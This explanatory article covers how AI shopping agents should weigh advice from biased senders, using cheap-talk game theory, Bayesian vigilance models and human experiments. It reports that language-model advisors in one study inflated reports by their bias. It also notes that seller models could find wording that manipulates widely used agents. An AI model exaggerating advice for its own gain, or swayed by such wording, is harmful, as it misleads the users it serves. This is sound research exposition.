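# How language models treat advice from sources with known biases

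## What is a biased report, and what is it to discount one?

A biased report is a statement by someone who knows more than the listener and stands to gain if the listener acts in a particular way. Salespeople, lobbyists and hired expert witnesses make such reports, and most listeners discount them, meaning they believe them somewhat less than they would believe a neutral party. Language models also receive biased reports, such as product listings, sponsored reviews and messages from other companies' software. How much weight a model gives each one affects what it tells users or buys for them.

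Economists and psychologists studied how far to believe an interested party before anyone tested language models on the question. In economics, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave a mathematical model of a well-informed sender whose message leads a receiver to take an action that affects both. In psychology, *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argued that humans have a suite of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from other people. Most experiments that put a language model in the receiver's place date from 2025 or later. One of them, *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2025), takes its tasks and its standard for judging the models from psychology.

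Suppose a woman asks her shopping agent, a language model allowed to browse and buy for her, to find a vacuum cleaner. One shop uses its own language model to deal with such agents. From the shop's sales and returns records, this model can predict fairly well which of two machines, one at $150 and one at $400, would suit her flat. It recommends the $400 machine to the agent. The company that operates the shop's model earns a commission on the sale price. The shop's page discloses the commission, so the shopping agent has this information.

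The shop's model is the advisor, which economists call the sender, the party that knows something and reports on it. The shopping agent is the receiver, which reads the message and then forms a belief or acts. Each side has payoffs, meaning what it gains or loses under each possible outcome. The advisor's side gets its commission, and the woman the agent acts for gets a machine that may or may not be worth its price. The bias is the gap between the purchase that pays the advisor best and the purchase that serves her best, and it is a known bias because the receiver has learned of it. The message may still be true, since the expensive machine may well be the right one for her.

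### Why costless talk can inform

Recommending the expensive machine instead of the cheap one does not in itself change the advisor's payoff. The buyer cannot check the recommendation before buying, and it binds nobody. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think it is a verbal confusion to conclude that cheap talk from an interested party is worthless. Talk does not affect payoffs directly, but the listener's response does, and a listener who acts on false information may do something that is bad for the speaker too.

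Farrell and Rabin give the example of a company, Rayco, that has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and an applicant, Sally, who alone knows whether her ability is high or low. If able people enjoy the demanding job and less able people would be miserable in it, Sally has no reason to lie, because she would also be worse off if Rayco put her in the wrong job. Rayco can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. This hurts Sally if she is able, because with Farrell and Rabin's numbers, Rayco's best choice given its initial fifty-fifty guess is to give every applicant the undemanding job.

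Game theorists call this outcome babbling. The messages bear no relation to the facts, and the receiver ignores them. It is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by changing only its own strategy. If Rayco ignores Sally's words, she has no reason to make them track the truth, and if they don't track the truth, Rayco is right to ignore them. This reasoning doesn't depend on what either party wants, so it holds even when their interests coincide. In *Cheap Talk*, an MIT lecture, Wolitzky (2024) notes that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium. He adds that no other kind exists when one side's gain is the other's loss, or when the sender wants the same action from the receiver whatever the facts are. The second condition applies to the two vacuum cleaners if the advisor cares only about its commission.

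Farrell and Rabin find the babbling equilibrium absurd when interests coincide, and they are surely right about people. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask something like "Why would she want me to think that?" A language model has learned the same meanings from human text, so it is unlikely to end up in a babbling equilibrium merely because it lacks a shared language. It is an open question whether it also takes the speaker's motive into account.

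Most commercial advice falls between the two versions of Sally's story. Suppose the advisor loses its commission if the woman returns the machine. It would still like to sell her a vacuum cleaner that slightly exceeds her needs, but not one she will return. Farrell and Rabin explain why a receiver can't correct for bias by subtracting a fixed amount from every claim when the advisor expects the discount. If Rayco subtracts a set amount from the ability Sally claims, Sally adds the same amount to her claim, and Rayco is still deceived.

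Vague reports can still be credible. Sobel and Crawford proved that in equilibrium the advisor in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in, and that under certain further assumptions the reports become more informative as the two parties' preferences become closer. Vague categories keep the advisor honest because they rule out small exaggerations, and the exaggerations still available are too large to be tempting.

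A small game from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of laboratory experiments on cheap talk, makes this easy to check by hand. Adapted to the shop, the game has a buyer who is equally likely to need a basic, a medium or a powerful machine. Her payoff is 8 for the right machine, 5 for one a grade too strong and 0 for anything else. The advisor's payoffs for the same three outcomes are 8, 9 and 0.

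Exact advice cannot last in this game, because an advisor facing a medium buyer would rather recommend the powerful machine. In one equilibrium, the advisor recommends the powerful machine to medium and powerful buyers alike and the basic machine to basic buyers. If it ever did recommend the medium machine, the buyer would treat that as a recommendation of the powerful one. A buyer who is told to get the powerful machine does best to get it, since it is worth 6.5 to her on average and the medium one 4. An advisor facing a basic buyer has no reason to recommend the powerful machine, which would earn it 0. Over the three cases, a buyer who knows the advice is biased and follows it averages 7, against 8 with perfect information and about 4.3 if she ignores the advisor and makes her best guess.

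### Discounting, credulity and overcorrection

To discount a report is to move one's belief less than its literal content would warrant, because of the advisor's motive. How much less depends on how the advisor uses its information. Suppose that ten customers like the woman come to the shop, and that the expensive machine is better for five of them. The advisor recommends it to those five and to three others, who need somewhat less machine. It recommends the cheap one to the last two, who would certainly return the expensive one. Eight customers are therefore told that the expensive machine is best for them, and this is true for five. A receiver that knew the advisor's habits would go from 50 per cent confidence in the expensive machine to about 63 per cent after reading the recommendation.

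Credulity is discounting less than the advisor's behaviour warrants. A shopping agent that notes the commission, lowers its confidence only to 95 per cent and buys is still credulous. This matters because at the warranted 63 per cent, an independent test would probably be worth reading before spending 400 dollars, and at 95 per cent it would not.

Overcorrection is discounting a report more than the advisor's behaviour warrants, which loses useful information. An agent overcorrects if it ignores the message and stays at 50 per cent, or if it drops to 30 per cent because the praise came from a seller. Ignoring the advisor and buying the cheap machine for all ten customers serves five of them badly, compared with three if the agent follows every recommendation. A less obvious way to overcorrect is to discount everything the source says, whichever way it points. The advisor tells two customers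 that the cheap machine will do, and this advice, which runs against its interest, is always right in this example. An agent that discounts it loses the advisor's most reliable recommendations.

Both words are defined by what the advisor actually does, which may differ from equilibrium play. Farrell and Rabin remark that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. If an advisor is more honest than its incentives would predict, a receiver makes a serious mistake by assuming a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information, and ignoring everything the advisor says. A best response, in the technical sense, is the action that does best against what the other party actually does. The shop example is too simple to show how to calculate the right discount or how to choose between these two standards.

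### Doubt about motive and doubt about competence

A receiver can have two different reasons for not believing an advisor. According to Sperber and colleagues, a reliable informant must be competent, meaning that they have genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that they intend to share it. Their example is Joan, whom one can generally trust on Japanese prints but less so when she is selling one, even though her knowledge is the same.

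Doubts about an advisor's competence and doubts about its motives call for different corrections. An advisor who knows little but has no stake will make mistakes in both directions, so the receiver should lean on its own prior opinion whichever way the advice points. An advisor with a commission makes mistakes mostly in one direction, so the receiver should discount its advice mainly when it points that way. If a model gives little weight to a salesman's praise, it may be accounting for his commission, or it may have learned to treat salesmen as poorly informed. An experimenter has to vary the incentive while holding expertise constant to tell these apart. Wu and colleagues observe that psychologists have mostly studied vigilance about competence, and that work on vigilance about motives is comparatively new.

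Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues describe it as the opposite of blind trust, and compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people move among strangers without worry because everyone pays some attention to everyone else. They add that adjusting trust to the topic, the audience and the circumstances takes mental effort, and that people often rely on a general impression of someone's trustworthiness instead. Receivers who do that will tend to trust Joan too much when she is selling or too little when she is not.

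### A stated bias and one the receiver must infer

In the vacuum cleaner example, the shop's page disclosed the commission. Much persuasive material doesn't disclose such incentives, so the receiver has to infer from the wording, the setting or the speaker's identity that someone may be profiting. Wu and colleagues tested both situations. In one experiment, the model is told who is recommending a product and what that person earns from it. There are sixteen combinations of four speakers, who differ in how close they are to the listener, and four payment sizes. In the other experiment, the model reads transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and has to judge the speaker's intentions and incentives for itself.

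Poor results in the second setting are harder to interpret because the receiver may not notice the motive in the first place, or may notice it and fail to act on it. A "sponsored" label would fix the first problem but would do little for a receiver that notices the label and believes the advertisement anyway.

### Free talk and a reporting rule fixed in advance

The advisors so far could say anything once they knew the facts. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who lacks that freedom. The sender chooses how to produce information before knowing the result, and the receiver sees both the choice and the undistorted result. In the main example, a prosecutor wants convictions, a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and both know that 30 in 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what tests to run and which witnesses to call, and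 must by law report the full outcome.

The prosecutor's best investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees that result, the odds of guilt are even, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 defendants in 100, even though she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her beliefs are exactly what the evidence supports, so she is not being credulous. But she gains nothing from the investigation, because she decides justly in 70 cases out of 100, as she would have by acquitting everybody.

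Without the obligation, the prosecutor will announce "guilty" every time and the judge will ignore him, an outcome called babbling. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, put both cases into one game with the same payoffs and vary only the probability that the sender must stick to the rule it announced. When that probability is zero and the receiver cannot verify messages, babbling is the only equilibrium they find. When the sender is fully bound, the receiver learns part of what the sender knows. They also consider a rule under which the sender may keep silent but may not misstate the facts. In theory, an unbound sender then reveals everything, because a sensible receiver treats silence as bad news. An ordinary product listing mixes these conditions, since a buyer can check the weight and the price but has to take "ideal for small flats" on trust.

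The receiver works out the discount differently for the two kinds of sender. If a published rule binds the sender, the receiver can calculate the discount from the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples are a rating agency's scoring procedure and a drug trial whose design the researchers must register before collecting data. If the sender is free to say anything, the receiver has to estimate how it behaves from its incentives or its record. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), a study that casts language models as the senders, argues that AI advisors belong in the second group because they write their messages after seeing the relevant facts and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders could verify. That seems right for the shop's model as things stand, though a shop that published its recommendation rule and let an auditor test it would move towards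 the prosecutor's position.

### Why the question arises for AI agents

Much of what a model reads online was put there to get readers to do something. Wu and colleagues mention partisan posts, word-of-mouth promotion and online reviews, and argue that an agent acting for a user has to take the motives behind such material into account. They doubt that current training teaches models to do this, since it rewards them for following the instructions in front of them and satisfying users, and not necessarily for considering the incentives of whoever wrote the text. As evidence, they cite earlier findings that pop-ups and other misleading content can distract agents from their tasks.

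More and more of the material will also come from other models. Hasani Balyani and colleagues list sales assistants that aim at purchases, recommender systems that aim at engagement and negotiating agents that aim at concessions. Any of these may write to a user's agent instead of to the user. The sellers' models will often have the most information in the exchange, so an agent that ignores them would lose useful information. Believing them too readily could harm more than one shopper, because a seller who finds wording that works on one copy of a widely used model can send it to every customer whose agent runs on that model.

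## How much should a receiver discount, and how is the discount measured?

A shopping agent that partly trusts a shop's model has to decide how much to discount its advice. Researchers use three standards for the right discount. Game theorists calculate what the receiver would do in equilibrium. Experimenters who know how the advisor behaves can calculate the best response to that behaviour. Psychologists calculate what a receiver should infer when it knows the advisor's incentive but is unsure of the advisor's goodwill. These standards can give different discounts for the same report, so a receiver that looks too trusting by one standard may look sensible by another.

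### The equilibrium standard

In the simplest case of Crawford and Sobel's model, the truth is a number s between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. For the vacuum cleaners, s could be the power that the woman's flat needs, on a scale from the weakest machine on the market to the strongest. The advisor knows s and sends a message. The receiver then picks an action a, the power of the machine it buys. The receiver loses (a − s)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The advisor loses (a − s − b)², so it wants an action b above the truth. Suppose b is 0.12 and both sides know it.

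Exact reports cannot last here either, because an advisor that knew s to be 0.40 would report 0.52 to a receiver that believed it.

Suppose instead that the advisor says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at some value t. A receiver that hears "low" knows that s lies between 0 and t, and the action with the smallest expected loss is the midpoint, t/2. If it hears "high", the best action is (1 + t)/2. The dividing line holds only if an advisor that finds s exactly at t is indifferent between the two messages. Its ideal action there is t + b, which must therefore lie halfway between the receiver's two actions:

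t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = t/2 + 1/4

This gives t = 1/2 − 2b, or 0.26 when b is 0.12. The receiver chooses 0.13 after "low" and 0.63 after "high". An advisor that knows that s is 0.26 wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both actions. If s is 0.20, the advisor wants 0.32, which is closer to 0.13, so it chooses to say "low".

When a number is equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval, its average squared distance from the midpoint is one-twelfth of the square of the interval's length. The receiver's expected loss is therefore (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. If it ignored the message and always chose 0.5, it would lose 1/12, or about 0.083. Most of the remaining loss occurs after "high", when the receiver loses 0.046 on average. After "low", which runs against the advisor's interest, it loses 0.006.

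At most two intervals fit in this case, though more would give the receiver more information. The indifference condition makes each interval 4b (0.48 here) longer than the one below it, so the second interval would be at least 0.48 long and a third at least 0.96. Smaller biases allow more intervals, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues calculate a maximum of four when b is 0.04 and seven when it is 0.01. When b is 0.25 or more, the formula for t gives zero or less, and the advisor can convey nothing.

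The receiver in this equilibrium reads each message as an interval and acts on the midpoint instead of subtracting b, so the size of its discount depends on the wording. If the advisor conveys "high" by saying "the state is above 0.26", the receiver takes the sentence literally and discounts nothing. But Blume, Lai and Lim point out in their survey of cheap-talk experiments that an advisor with good news might more naturally claim the top of the scale. If every advisor who sees a state in the upper interval says "the state is 1", nearly all of them are lying, and the receiver still chooses 0.63. That is a discount of 0.37, about three times the bias.

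One weakness of the equilibrium standard is that a receiver that chooses 0.5 whatever it hears also meets it, because babbling is an equilibrium of this game too. Hasani Balyani and colleagues use the most informative equilibrium as their benchmark, which is reasonable for detecting advisors that reveal more than the theory allows. It is less clearly right for judging a receiver, because a receiver cannot make an uncooperative advisor informative.

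### The best response to an actual advisor

An equilibrium receiver does well if its advisor also plays the equilibrium, but there is little reason to expect that. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested as advisors reported the state plus their bias unless the prompt suggested otherwise. A receiver that subtracts the bias of 0.12 from these reports recovers the true state exactly. One that instead sorts them into "low" and "high" and acts on the midpoint of each range discards information and has an average loss of 0.035.

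More generally, let the advisor report s + kb, where k measures how much it exaggerates, and let the receiver subtract jb. The receiver's action is then s + (k − j)b, and its loss is (k − j)²b². For b = 0.12, this gives the following losses, if reports and actions may run past the end of the scale:

| Advisor adds | Receiver subtracts 0 | Receiver subtracts 0.12 | Receiver subtracts 0.24 | Receiver subtracts 0.36 |
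|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (k = 0) | 0 | 0.0144 | 0.0576 | 0.1296 |
| 0.12 (k = 1) | 0.0144 | 0 | 0.0144 | 0.0576 |
| 0.24 (k = 2) | 0.0576 | 0.0144 | 0 | 0.0144 |
| 0.36 (k = 3) | 0.1296 | 0.0576 | 0.0144 | 0 |

A credulous receiver, which believes every word of an advisor with k = 1, loses 0.0144, less than half of what a receiver loses in equilibrium. The advisor is better off too, since it gets exactly the action it wants, whereas in equilibrium it loses about 0.050. The advantage of naive belief is proportionally larger at smaller biases. When b is 0.04, a receiver that fully believes the exaggerated advice loses 0.0016, against 0.0132 in the most informative equilibrium.

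Believing the advisor is worse than ignoring it when the exaggeration is large. Against an advisor with k = 3, a receiver that subtracts nothing loses 0.130, while one that ignores the message loses 0.083. Subtracting too much can be just as harmful, since a receiver that subtracts 0.36 from an honest advisor's reports also loses 0.130. When the bias b is 0.12, the receiver does better than in equilibrium if its correction is off by less than about 1.6 times b, and better than by ignoring the advisor if it is off by less than about 2.4 times b.

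The numbers k and j correspond to levels in level-k, an economic theory of how people reason in games. Blume, Lai and Lim describe the version that the economists Cai and Wang applied to cheap talk. A level-0 advisor tells the truth, and a level-0 receiver believes it. A level-1 advisor adds b, because that is the best response to a receiver who believes the advice. A level-1 receiver subtracts b, because that is the best response to a level-1 advisor. A level-2 advisor expects the subtraction and adds 2b, a level-2 receiver subtracts 2b, and so on. The zeros in the table are where the receiver's level matches the advisor's. The reasoning itself does not determine the level at which the two parties will stop.

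Cai and Wang treated level-0 players as truthful and trusting, although modellers often assume that they choose at random, because randomness could not account for how people behaved. This ties the whole sequence of levels to the ordinary meaning of words. They also included a "sophisticated" type of player, who responds to the mixture of levels actually present. A sophisticated receiver meets the best-response standard.

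When the scale has a maximum, different states can produce the same exaggerated report. If no report may exceed 1, an advisor with k = 3 reports 1 whenever s is 0.64 or more. Subtracting 0.36 from that report gives 0.64, the lowest state it could represent, but the receiver's best action is 0.82, the middle of the range. So a report can represent an interval of states even when the players don't reason about equilibrium. With a large enough bias, the advisor sends the same report in every state, and the receiver learns nothing from it. For example, in Cai and Wang's game, where the state is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, the level-2 advisor is predicted to say 9 every time.

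A receiver may also face several kinds of advisor and be unable to tell them apart. If half are honest and half add 0.24, the best deduction is the average, 0.12 (again leaving aside the ends of the scale), but the receiver is still off by 0.12 every time. It can avoid this squared error of 0.0144 only by learning which advisors are honest.

The best-response standard requires a record of what the advisor said and what was true each time. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had one because they generated the states themselves. They used a statistical rule as the receiver, fitting it to four-fifths of an advisor's messages and applying it to the remaining fifth. The rule failed when a new prompt led some advisors to name intervals instead of single numbers. It treated a message naming the seventh interval as the number 7, and one placing the state between 0.51 and 0.74 as 0.51. As a result, one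 advisor had stated its intervals almost exactly, but the rule scored it as revealing very little. The researchers corrected this by fitting a separate rule for each type of message.

An advisor's record can also go out of date, for example if the advisor notices the discount and exaggerates more. Equilibrium avoids this problem because, by definition, the advisor can't do better by changing its behaviour. The best-response standard therefore suits cases where the advisor's behaviour is settled, either by habit or because an experimenter wrote it into the test.

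### Inference when the motive is uncertain

Often a receiver has no record of the advisor. It knows that the advisor earns something from a sale but can only guess how much the advisor cares about the buyer. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) proposes a Bayesian model of how to reason in this situation, which Wu and colleagues adopted as the standard for judging language models. In this model, the receiver starts with prior probabilities and updates them according to how likely the advisor would have been to say the same thing in each possible case.

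The speaker, in this model, cares about a mixture of two rewards. R_L is what the listener gets from an action and R_S is what the speaker gets. The weight λ, the speaker's benevolence, runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one:

joint reward = λ × R_L + (1 − λ) × R_S

The speaker then chooses what to say by imagining a literal listener, who takes utterances at face value and acts on them. The speaker picks each utterance with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected joint reward), where β measures how reliably the speaker picks the utterance with the highest expected reward. The choice is random at β = 0, and at very high β the speaker always picks that utterance.

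The real listener reasons backwards from the utterance:

P(R_L | utterance) ∝ P(utterance | R_L, R_S, λ) × P(R_L) × P(R_S) × P(λ)

If the listener is unsure of λ or R_S, it adds up the results over their possible values, each weighted by its probability.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buying it gives the listener +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad. The speaker earns 1 from a sale. A literal listener buys if the speaker recommends the product, but if the speaker stays silent, nobody buys and both rewards are 0. Let β be 2 and let λ, the weight on the listener's reward, be 0.8. The joint reward from recommending a good product is then 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so the speaker recommends it with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. For a bad product, the joint reward is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, and the speaker recommends it with probability 0.23. After a recommendation, the listener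 should believe the product is good with probability 0.88/(0.88 + 0.23), or 0.79.

With λ = 0.2, a good product again gives a joint reward of 1, because both parties gain 1 from the sale. But a bad one now gives −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, so the speaker recommends it with probability 0.77. The listener should move only from 0.50 to 0.53. The following figures add a speaker who earns 3 instead of 1:

| Speaker | Recommends if good | Recommends if bad | Belief after a recommendation | Belief after silence |
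|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.8, earns 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| λ = 0.8, earns 3 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| λ = 0.2, earns 1 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| λ = 0.2, earns 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

A larger commission weakens a recommendation but makes silence more informative, because a silent speaker is passing up more money. Tripling the commission lowers the listener's belief by 0.09 when the speaker is mostly benevolent, but by only about 0.03 when the speaker is mostly selfish, because the listener hardly believed that speaker to begin with.

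Now suppose the speaker earns 1 and the listener thinks λ = 0.8 and λ = 0.2 equally likely. A speaker of unknown type recommends a bad product half the time, so a recommendation should raise the listener's belief that the product is good to 0.64. Because selfish speakers recommend more often, it should also raise the listener's probability that this speaker is selfish from 50 to about 60 per cent.

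Unlike in equilibrium, the speaker in this model makes mistakes and assumes the listener will take its advice literally, without discounting it. In level-k terms, the speaker is an error-prone level-1 advisor and the listener is also at level 1. If the speaker anticipated the listener's scepticism, it would behave differently and the calculated discount would be wrong.

The three standards give different answers in this example. In the most informative equilibrium, a speaker with λ = 0.8 who earns 1 recommends only good products, because selling a bad one would lower its joint reward. The listener should therefore be certain that a recommended product is good, whereas the Bayesian model gives 0.79. A speaker with λ = 0.2 wants the sale either way, so the only equilibrium is babbling, and the listener's belief should stay at 0.50. The best response depends only on the advisor's record, which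 for the shop's model warranted a belief of about 0.63. A listener that used the Bayesian model would trust this advisor too much if it guessed λ = 0.8 and too little if it guessed 0.2. A guess of 0.5 would give 0.64, which is almost right.

The right standard for whether a receiver serves its user well is the best response to the advisors it actually meets, but that standard is not always available. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues that states the speaker's payment, the speakers are characters in a vignette, such as a close friend with a referral bonus, and there is no real product or sale. Because these speakers have no actual behaviour to respond to, a Bayesian model of a plausible speaker is about the best standard an experimenter can use. It can show whether a language model's judgement is coherent, but not whether the model would do well in a market.

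### The weight given to advice

The simplest measure of discounting is how far the receiver moves towards the advice, which Wu and colleagues call the proportion shift. The receiver makes a first guess, sees the advisor's number and gives a final answer. The weight given to the advice is the distance moved divided by the distance between the first guess and the advice. A receiver that starts at 3, sees advice of 7 and ends at 4 has given the advice a weight of 0.25.

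A receiver may give advice little weight because it doubts the adviser's competence or because it doubts the adviser's motives. Wu and colleagues separate these with a game in which the adviser has an easy counting task and the receiver has a harder version with the same answers. The receiver sees either the adviser's advice, which may be dishonest, or the adviser's own answer, which the receiver has "spied". Both come from the same player with the same knowledge, so if the receiver gives less weight to the advice than to the spied answer, the difference reflects the possibility of dishonesty.

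The weight suits cases in which the receiver should compromise between its own guess and the advisor's, but it works badly when the advisor exaggerates by a constant amount. Suppose the advisor always adds 0.12, the receiver knows this, and the receiver's own first guess is 0.50. If the report is 0.90, the truth is 0.78 and the right weight is 0.70. If the report is 0.60, the truth is 0.48 and the receiver should move slightly away from the advice, a weight of −0.20. No single weight is right for this advisor, so an average over many trials would be a poor measure of whether the receiver had understood the bias.

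### Correlation with the Bayesian model

Wu and colleagues' main measure is the correlation between a language model's judgments and the Bayesian model's predictions. For each combination of speaker and payment, they ask the language model how good the recommended option is, and they call the answer the influence score. In separate conversations, they ask it how much each speaker cares about the listener and how much each payment would matter to the speaker. They put these answers into the Bayesian model, which predicts an influence score for every combination. They then compute Pearson's correlation coefficient between the predicted and actual scores, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

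The coefficient does not measure the height or slope of that line. The table below lists the beliefs that the Bayesian model prescribes for the four speakers above, along with the reports of two invented receivers. The credulous receiver reports 0.8 plus a fifth of the prescribed belief, and the suspicious one reports the prescribed belief minus 0.3.

| Speaker | Bayesian model | Credulous receiver | Suspicious receiver |
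|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.8, earns 1 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| λ = 0.8, earns 3 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| λ = 0.2, earns 1 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| λ = 0.2, earns 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Both receivers have a correlation of 1 with the Bayesian model. Yet the credulous receiver is 90 per cent confident in a product praised by a selfish speaker with a large commission, even though that recommendation is almost uninformative, and the suspicious receiver would not buy from anybody. A high correlation is good evidence that a receiver ranks speakers sensibly and spaces them in about the right proportions, but not that its discounts are the right size.

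The procedure also uses each language model's own trust scores, so it tests whether the model's judgements are consistent with each other. A model that believed strangers to be kinder than close friends, and consistently acted on that belief, could score perfectly. A simple heuristic might also score well. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) contrasts rational inference with simple heuristics as accounts of how people combine a speaker's incentives and intentions. A heuristic that starts from trust in the speaker and subtracts a fixed amount for a large commission would put these four speakers in the same order as the Bayesian model. To distinguish this heuristic from Bayesian inference, an experimenter would have to check whether the commission matters more when the speaker is trusted, as it does in the Bayesian model.

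An experimenter could recover the size of the discount by also reporting the slope and intercept of the line. With the Bayesian prediction on the horizontal axis, a well-calibrated receiver would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The credulous receiver's slope is 0.2, so it barely reacts to motive. The slope and intercept would still only compare the receiver with the Bayesian model, whose β and literal listener are assumptions.

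### Regret

Regret is the payoff that a receiver gives up by not playing the best response, given the information it had. In the exaggeration game it equals the loss in the table, because the best response there never loses anything. Regret is in units that matter to the user, such as dollars, but measuring it requires a game with real payoffs and an advisor whose behaviour the experimenter knows.

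How well a receiver appears to do depends on the benchmark. Hasani Balyani and colleagues report a quantity similar to regret, the oracle gap, which is the receiver's loss minus its loss in the most informative equilibrium. A receiver that believes an advisor with k = 1 has a regret of 0.0144, which it could correct by subtracting 0.12. But its oracle gap is about −0.021, because it does better than the equilibrium receiver.

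Regret also differs from disappointment. A listener that buys on a warranted belief of 0.79 will get a bad product about one time in five, even though buying was the right choice each time. A score based only on purchase outcomes includes bad luck, so it needs many trials to be informative.

An error in belief produces no regret if it doesn't change the receiver's choice. If the warranted belief is 0.79 and the receiver believes 0.95, it would buy with either belief, and the purchase is worth 0.58 on average. If there is also an alternative worth 0.70 for certain, a receiver with the warranted belief takes the alternative. The credulous receiver values the recommended product at 0.90, so it buys the product and gets 0.12 less on average than the alternative would have given it. A test can therefore fail to detect credulity if it offers only easy choices, where both receivers choose the same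 option.

### Discrimination and general suspicion

None of these measures shows directly whether a receiver can tell good reports from bad ones, because a receiver can cut its losses from bad advice simply by accepting less of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard framework for decisions under uncertainty, measures that ability separately from the receiver's overall willingness to accept advice. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to language models whose users press for a different answer, which is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The model either concedes or holds firm. The pressure comes from a user and not from an advisor with a stated incentive, but the method carries over directly.

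The hit rate H is the share of good recommendations that the receiver accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of bad ones that it accepts. The theory treats each decision as a comparison between the receiver's conviction that the recommendation is good and a threshold. Conviction varies from case to case in a bell-shaped distribution, with a higher average for good recommendations than for bad ones and the same spread for both. The two quantities are:

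d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. The sensitivity d′ measures discrimination and is the distance between the two averages. The position of the threshold is c, which is negative for a receiver that accepts readily and positive for a reluctant one. Basta and colleagues call c by its usual name in the field, response bias, which is unrelated to an advisor's bias.

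Suppose that a receiver accepts 84 per cent of good recommendations and 50 per cent of bad ones. Its d′ is about 1 and its c about −0.5. After a warning about sellers, it accepts 50 per cent of the good ones and 16 per cent of the bad. Its d′ is still about 1, but its c has risen to about +0.5. The receiver has become more suspicious but no better at telling good recommendations from bad. If it had still accepted 84 per cent of the good ones but only 16 per cent of the bad, its d′ would have risen to about 2.

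A receiver can discriminate between reports only if something distinguishes them. If it sees only the shop's recommendation, it cannot tell which customers the expensive machine suits. Useful cues might be the size of the commission, the product's specifications or the advisor's record. A low d′ may therefore mean that the receiver overlooked such cues or that the test did not provide any.

The best threshold depends on how common good advice is and on what mistakes cost. If bad purchases lose as much as good ones gain, the best value of c is 0 when half the recommendations are good, and about −1.4 when 80 per cent are good and the receiver's d′ is 1. At −1.4, the receiver accepts 97 per cent of the good recommendations and 81 per cent of the bad ones. An experimenter who counted only the accepted bad recommendations would call this receiver credulous, although any more suspicious threshold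 would leave its user worse off.

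## What do people do when they are told of an advisor's bias?

Economists have tested Crawford and Sobel's theory on students since the 1990s, in games where both players know from the start what the advisor stands to gain. Receivers usually trust the advice more than the theory's equilibrium predicts. Whether they trust it too much depends on how honest the advisors are, and advisors are generally more honest than their payoffs give them reason to be.

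### Cheap talk with a stated bias

Cai and Wang (2006) ran Crawford and Sobel's game with a state of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and let the receiver choose any whole number from 1 to 9. They focused on a bias so large that babbling is the only equilibrium, but the messages still affected what receivers chose. Advisors were more truthful, and receivers more trusting, than the theory allows.

Advisors and receivers still earned about what equilibrium predicts, although both would have been better off with honest advice, correctly interpreted. Blume, Lai and Lim explain this using Cai and Wang's classification of the players by level of reasoning. Few players were at level 0, where advisors tell the truth and receivers trust them. The most common types of receiver either discounted advice heavily or responded to the actual mix of advisors, so honest advisors seldom met receivers who believed them.

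Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, ran a simpler version and tracked the advisors' eyes. The advisor saw a state and sent a message, and the receiver then chose an action, all numbers from 1 to 5. The receiver earned 110 points for matching the state, and 90, 57, 17 or -29 for missing it by one, two, three or four. The advisor's payoffs had the same shape but peaked when the action equaled the state plus a bias of 0, 1 or 2. The receiver knew the bias. With no bias, advisors almost always told the truth and receivers believed them. With a bias of 2, a receiver in equilibrium ignores the message and chooses 3, but the correlations between states, messages and actions were about 0.3.

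The eye-tracking suggests one reason advisors revealed so much. They looked at the payoffs for the true state about five times as long as at those for any other state, as if they had trouble imagining a receiver who didn't know the true state. Their pupils also widened more when they told bigger lies, which fits either guilt or mental effort. *Preferences vs. strategic thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) favours strategic calculation over moral reluctance to lie as the explanation, since most of the strategic truth-telling in its experiment matched the best response to the players' beliefs.

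Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the five-number game with 118 students in Taiwan. From their own data they worked out which action would have paid the receiver best after each message:

| Message received | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action when the bias is 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Best action when the bias is 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

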